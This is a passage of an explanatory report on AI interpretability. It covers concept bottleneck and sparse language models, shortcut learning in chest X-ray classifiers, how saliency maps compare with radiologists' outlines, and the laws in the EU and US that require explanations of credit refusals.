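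The resulting saliency map is part of the model's own computation. It avoids the failure of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when researchers randomised the network. But some objections to feature attribution still apply. The weight on each patch depends on the other patches, so covering the ears wouldn't necessarily reduce the score by 3.2. The map also shows how much the ears contributed but not what the network detected in them, which was Rudin's complaint about the husky and the flute. The network merges neighbouring patches in its later layers and, by convention, their contribution is divided equally between them, so the map's finest details partly reflect that convention.

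Concept bottleneck models address the complaint about missing detail more directly. One part of the model predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as "yellow wings" or "hooked beak", and a second part predicts the bird's species from these concepts alone. An expert who sees that the model has predicted the wrong wing colour can correct it and get a new prediction. However, someone has to label the concepts in the training images, and the model will lose accuracy if the list of concepts leaves out something important.

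The first part of the model usually scores each concept from 0 to 1, and it can reduce that loss by encoding extra information in the scores. Suppose a bank's model has the concept "high debt" and gives 0.91 to indebted applicants from one postcode and 0.92 to those from another. A reader would interpret both numbers as "high debt", but the second part of the model can use the difference to treat the postcodes differently. Researchers call this concept leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) showed that these models encode information beyond their concepts and that the obvious remedies don't fully prevent it.

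Comparing accuracy alone can be misleading, because a concept model may pass hidden information through small differences in its concept scores, such as 0.91 versus 0.92. If it matches a black box only for that reason, the result doesn't show that an interpretable model can do the job equally well. Forcing every concept to be exactly 0 or 1 would remove these small differences, but it could also reduce accuracy.

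Prototype and concept models need the same tests as post-hoc explanations. When a neural network computes the prototypes or concepts, someone has to test whether they represent what they appear to represent. People can check a rule list by reading it, because the model applies a condition such as "more than three prior offences" exactly as written.

### Language models that are easier to read

In their 2026 *Position* paper, Rudin and her co-authors accept that nobody knows how to build a language model that is interpretable by design. Researchers have built models with some readable parts, but either these parts cover only some of the computation, or the models are much smaller or more expensive than ordinary ones.

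*Backpack Language Models* (2023), by Hewitt and colleagues, describes a model that gives each word several fixed lists of numbers, each of which may capture a different sense of the word. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of these lists, so changing one has a fairly predictable effect. A Backpack model with 170 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary model with 124 million, which is a modest difference in size. But an ordinary transformer computes the weights, so people can't tell from the model why one sense mattered more than another in a particular sentence.

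*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) applies the bottleneck idea to text. In classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, its models were about as accurate as black boxes. Generating text is harder because no list of concepts covers everything a writer might need, so the text generator also has units with no assigned meaning. The researchers trained these units not to carry information about the concepts, but everything else the model needs to write a sentence can still pass through them without being interpreted.

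In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to simplify the whole network. They trained small language models with most of the connections fixed at zero, so that each unit was connected to only a few others. They then gave the models simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the matching quotation mark, and removed every part that a task didn't need. The remaining network was often small enough to follow, and many of its units corresponded to recognisable concepts.

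Removing more connections made the models easier to understand but less capable. Larger models had a better balance of interpretability and capability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections. Even the smallest Pythia model in the tests of sparse autoencoders had 70 million parameters, and the models people use every day are far larger. The sparse models were also very inefficient to train and run.

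Sparse models aren't interpretable in the same sense as a rule list either, because nobody can read a whole one and predict what it will write. Researchers still have to choose a task, remove the parts of the model it doesn't need and work out what the rest is doing, all after training. The sparse connections make that work easier, but the result is still an explanation of one behaviour at a time.

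Gao and colleagues also reported early attempts to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one by linking the activations of the two. This would avoid replacing a capable language model with a weaker one. But the sparse model would then be a kind of surrogate, so researchers would have to show that it works the way the dense model does, not merely that it gives the same answers.

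## Explanations in medicine, credit and law

Hospitals and banks both use models that few people understand. A hospital and its software supplier both want to know whether a diagnostic model responds to disease, but a bank that has refused a loan gains nothing by helping the applicant find a flaw in the decision. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call the hospital's situation cooperative and the bank's adversarial. They think post-hoc explanations have many uses when everyone shares a goal, but are pointless or even harmful when the people giving and receiving them have opposing interests.

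### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems but 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

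The higher figure is misleading. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the test therefore came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. A program that ignored the images and simply ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have an AUC of about

$$0.92\times0.80+\tfrac12\,(0.92\times0.20+0.08\times0.80)=0.86.$$

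The first term counts the pairs in which the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the other patient was at the NIH. The second counts pairs from the same hospital, which the program could only rank at random. Zech and colleagues tested such a program and found an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC was 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on images from the NIH alone.

To check that the network was exploiting this difference, they trained it on five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had the same overall rate of pneumonia but a different split of cases between the hospitals.

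| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. But every unequal division improved the network's results at the hospitals that supplied the training data, and none of these gains carried over to Indiana.

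Heat maps played a small part in this discovery. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heat maps highlighted a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right. But the network divided each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Someone who saw only the heat maps might have thought that covering the marker would solve the problem.

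The "portable" example also supports post-hoc explanation less than Rudin suggested when she said that an explained black box would have revealed the problem. Zech and colleagues found that a network could perfectly separate Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours and distinctive text, including a note that the scanner was portable. The researchers noticed these differences only by looking through the images.

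### Shortcuts in COVID-19 models

Explanations were more useful to DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They copied the design of several published systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The developers of those systems had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, and the copy did the same. Its 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and its negative images came from an NIH collection of about 112,000. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. On images from Valencia, Spain, the networks lost half their performance.

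DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps to find out what the networks were using. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images, and the patients' shoulders. The researchers then trained generative networks to change a negative image until it resembled a positive one, and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders of the images.

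The researchers then tested these suspicions by editing X-rays by hand. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the predictions moved in the expected direction and changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of an image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

This is a convincing example of a useful explanation, because the maps suggested a cause and a separate experiment confirmed it. It is also a favourable case, because the markers are easy to see and DeGrave and colleagues already knew that networks in earlier work had relied on text in X-rays. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues had much less success with planted signals that the user didn't know about.

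Some real shortcuts are as hard to see as those planted signals. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. As with the planted blur, a heat map would be a poor way to discover this. The researchers instead trained separate networks to detect particular shortcuts. They found no such shortcuts in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This approach is limited because someone has to think of a shortcut before training a detector for it.

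Simpler models didn't solve the problem either. DeGrave and colleagues tried a smaller neural network and a logistic regression, and both lost just as much performance on new data. Reducing a model's complexity therefore doesn't necessarily stop it from relying on a shortcut. This wasn't a fair test of interpretable models, though, because the regression used 1,024 features from another neural network, so nobody could have interpreted it.

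A systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models for COVID-19 imaging, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Heat maps compared with radiologists

Doctors might also use a heat map to find the disease in an image. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested how well this works. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. The researchers treated these outlines as correct and compared them with outlines from seven saliency methods, including GradCAM and Integrated Gradients. They also compared them with outlines by three other radiologists, to see how closely experts agree.

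One measure was the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area that they cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{area inside both outlines}}{\text{area inside at least one outline}}.$$

If a radiologist outlines 100 pixels and a heat map highlights 400, of which 80 are inside the outline, the result is $80/420\approx0.19$. The other measure was more lenient and counted a hit whenever the brightest point of the heat map was inside the correct outline.

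GradCAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was about a quarter worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate was nearly 30% worse. It did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. This is partly to be expected, because GradCAM uses a network's last convolutional layer, which divides the image into a coarse grid. However, its overlap was better than the radiologists' for two findings that affect larger areas of the lung, atelectasis (partial collapse) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material).

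The most striking result was for medical devices visible on the X-ray, such as tubes. The network detected them very well (AUC 0.969), but the brightest point of the heat map was on a device only about 36% of the time. The comparison included only images in which the network had correctly detected the finding, so detection errors can't explain the misses.

A map that disagrees with radiologists can still be faithful to the network. If a network relies on a metal marker in the corner, a faithful heat map will highlight the corner and score zero. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network or the saliency method was at fault. The map is unreliable for a doctor looking for a small lesion in either case, but the experiment doesn't show whether it reflects what the network uses, which is what a developer wants to know. Arun and colleagues tested eight saliency methods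 on X-rays in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023) and also concluded that the use of these methods in medicine needs more scrutiny.

### Is explanation a false hope?

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued against relying on post-hoc explanations because current methods can't properly reassure a doctor about a decision for one patient. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing what the network detected there, and a doctor will tend to assume it was whatever she would have looked for. They recommended thorough testing, including on data from other hospitals, and warned against requiring explanations for models in clinical use. They still thought explanation methods could help developers find faults.

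A year earlier, DeGrave and colleagues had concluded almost the opposite, that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. They pointed out that a shortcut can work in new hospitals too. A network can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both the old and the new data, a network that uses sex as a clue will pass a test at the new hospital without having learned much about lungs.

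This is a good objection to relying on one overall score from another hospital, but measuring the network's performance separately for men and women could answer it, because a clue about sex can't help to rank patients of the same sex. Someone would first have to suspect that sex was the problem, and an explanation might help with that. The two positions are therefore easier to reconcile than their recommendations suggest. Developers can use explanations to decide what to test, while a doctor with one patient and no time to edit X-rays gets much less from a heat map. The experiment with hospital clinicians, in which heat maps gave little protection against biased models, fits this view.

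Other authors disagree about how much explanations matter to doctors. *To explain or not to explain* (2022) collects arguments that clinicians care more about whether a system is accurate and well tested than about how it produces its output. It also warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) argues that doctors need reasons they can discuss with patients, who have to make an informed choice, and that reasons could also affect a doctor's legal liability. But it calls existing methods "somewhat unsatisfactory", so it defends the goal of explanation more than the methods themselves. Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations against the charge of false hope more directly, by arguing that an imperfect explanation can still help a clinician notice a mistake.

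Recent research hasn't resolved the technical complaints. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) lists instability, inconsistent methods, limited fidelity to the model and insufficient clinical validation. Without enough clinical validation, hospitals can't point to solid evidence that explanations improve care, and critics have to argue mostly from laboratory results.

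### When the bank chooses the explanation

The medical examples assume that whoever produces the explanation wants it to be right. Bordt and colleagues consider what happens without that assumption. A bank that has to explain a refusal must make several technical decisions, and each can change the explanation:

| What the bank chooses | What Bordt and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| The explanation method | Four methods gave clearly different attributions for the same prediction about one person's income |
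| The counterfactual | Each person in a set of German credit records had more than 100 |
| The model | Two models agreed on 94% of predictions in a diabetes dataset, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each |
| The comparison group | In an artificial example, changing the group moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other |

The comparison group can affect an explanation even when anyone can follow the model. In the earlier example, a bank gives 2 points for each £1,000 of income and 5 for each year of account age, and the applicant had 60 + 35 = 95 points. Suppose the bank lends to anyone with at least 100. For a model that adds up points, each SHAP value is the applicant's points for that feature minus the comparison group's average for it.

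| Comparison group | Average income | Average account age | SHAP value for income | SHAP value for account age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | £42,000 | 6 years | −24 | +5 |
| Applicants who only just qualified | £31,000 | 8 years | −2 | −5 |

When the bank compares her with all applicants, only her income counts against her, but when it compares her with those who only just qualified, her account age counts against her most. Both calculations are correct, and the bank could justify using either group. If it expects applicants to dispute one reason, it can send them the other.

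The applicant can't check that choice because she sees only one of the possible explanations and can't run the model herself. People also can't judge an explanation by its appearance. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. Researchers have also shown that a provider can hide discrimination from explanation methods.

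An outside examiner who could query the bank's model would be in a stronger position, because she could check whether the bank's explanations are consistent with its decisions. But Bordt and colleagues argue that this access makes the explanations useless, and that she should instead test the model directly for discrimination, using data and tests of her own choosing.

This argument goes a little too far, because explanations can suggest what to test, as they did for DeGrave and colleagues, who chose and produced their own. An examiner could do the same, so the argument counts against explanations from an interested party rather than against explanation methods in general.

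Bordt and colleagues also claim that a complicated black box has no unique true reason for a decision, but that doesn't make every explanation arbitrary. For example, if our applicant had earned £33,000 and everything else had stayed the same, they would have scored 66 + 35 = 101 points and got the loan.

One more year with her accounts would also have given her exactly 100 points. The bank can choose which true statement to send, and that statement can mislead someone who takes it for the whole reason.

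A regulator could limit this freedom by fixing the method and the comparison group for every lender. Shared settings would stop lenders from picking convenient ones, even though Bordt and colleagues doubt that anyone can find uniquely right settings. Each lender would still choose its own model, and in one of Bordt and colleagues' experiments, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for another.

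Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism does not apply to inherently interpretable models, though they knew of no research on such models in adversarial settings. An applicant who has the bank's rule list can apply it to her own case and check whether the bank followed it. Reasons written by a language model would probably make the problem worse, because a bank could generate dozens of justifications for one refusal and send the one that is hardest to contest, and not even a formula would constrain their content.

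### What the law requires

Three legal duties are particularly relevant to a refused applicant. None refers to faithfulness by name, but two come close to requiring it:

| Law | What the applicant can ask for | Must it match the actual decision? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | How the system used her data to reach the result | Yes, it must describe what the company "actually applied" |
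| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The article doesn't say so explicitly |
| US credit law | The principal reasons for the refusal | Yes, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender used |

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, would have to settle the question. It largely did so in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

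The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said that it had weighted certain data about her equally. But the information she received contradicted the decision, because it suggested that her credit was very good.

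The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from this duty. On a natural reading, a surrogate that reproduces the system's decisions by a different procedure wouldn't be enough, because that procedure wasn't the one applied to her data.

The explanation also has to be concise and intelligible. The court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, so disclosing a model doesn't by itself explain it. It suggested that a national court could accept information about how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and it lets the company choose among many counterfactuals.

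The Austrian court had asked whether the customer must be able to check that the information is accurate. Its expert had recommended giving her the formula, her values for each factor, and, for comparison, a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice considered this question together with two others and didn't mention checking in its answer. It did say that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the result it had told her and the one it had actually produced.

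A company can't withhold everything by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An official could therefore see material that the applicant can't, though the judgment describes this as a way to balance competing rights, not to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

These rights apply to decisions made solely by automated means, but a company that only calculates scores can't always avoid them by leaving the final decision to someone else. The court ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

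Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions in which people play a larger part. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems, including most that assess creditworthiness, to make a decision that significantly affects someone. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A false explanation could hardly be meaningful, but the article sets no test of whether an explanation matches the model. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

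Under the original Act, Article 86 would have applied from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of these duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so applicants may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

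In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle people who are refused credit to specific reasons. The official commentary says that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal reason. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular saying that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circular.

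The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those at or just above the pass mark, which are the two comparison groups in the points example. With the first method, the lender would give our applicant's income as the reason for her refusal, and with the second it would put the age of her accounts first.

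A neural network doesn't have separate points for each factor, so a lender would have to estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP, and the choice of method would affect which reasons the lender reports. The lender also doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice that lists only "age of accounts" may be accurate, but the applicant wouldn't learn from it that one more year would have been enough.
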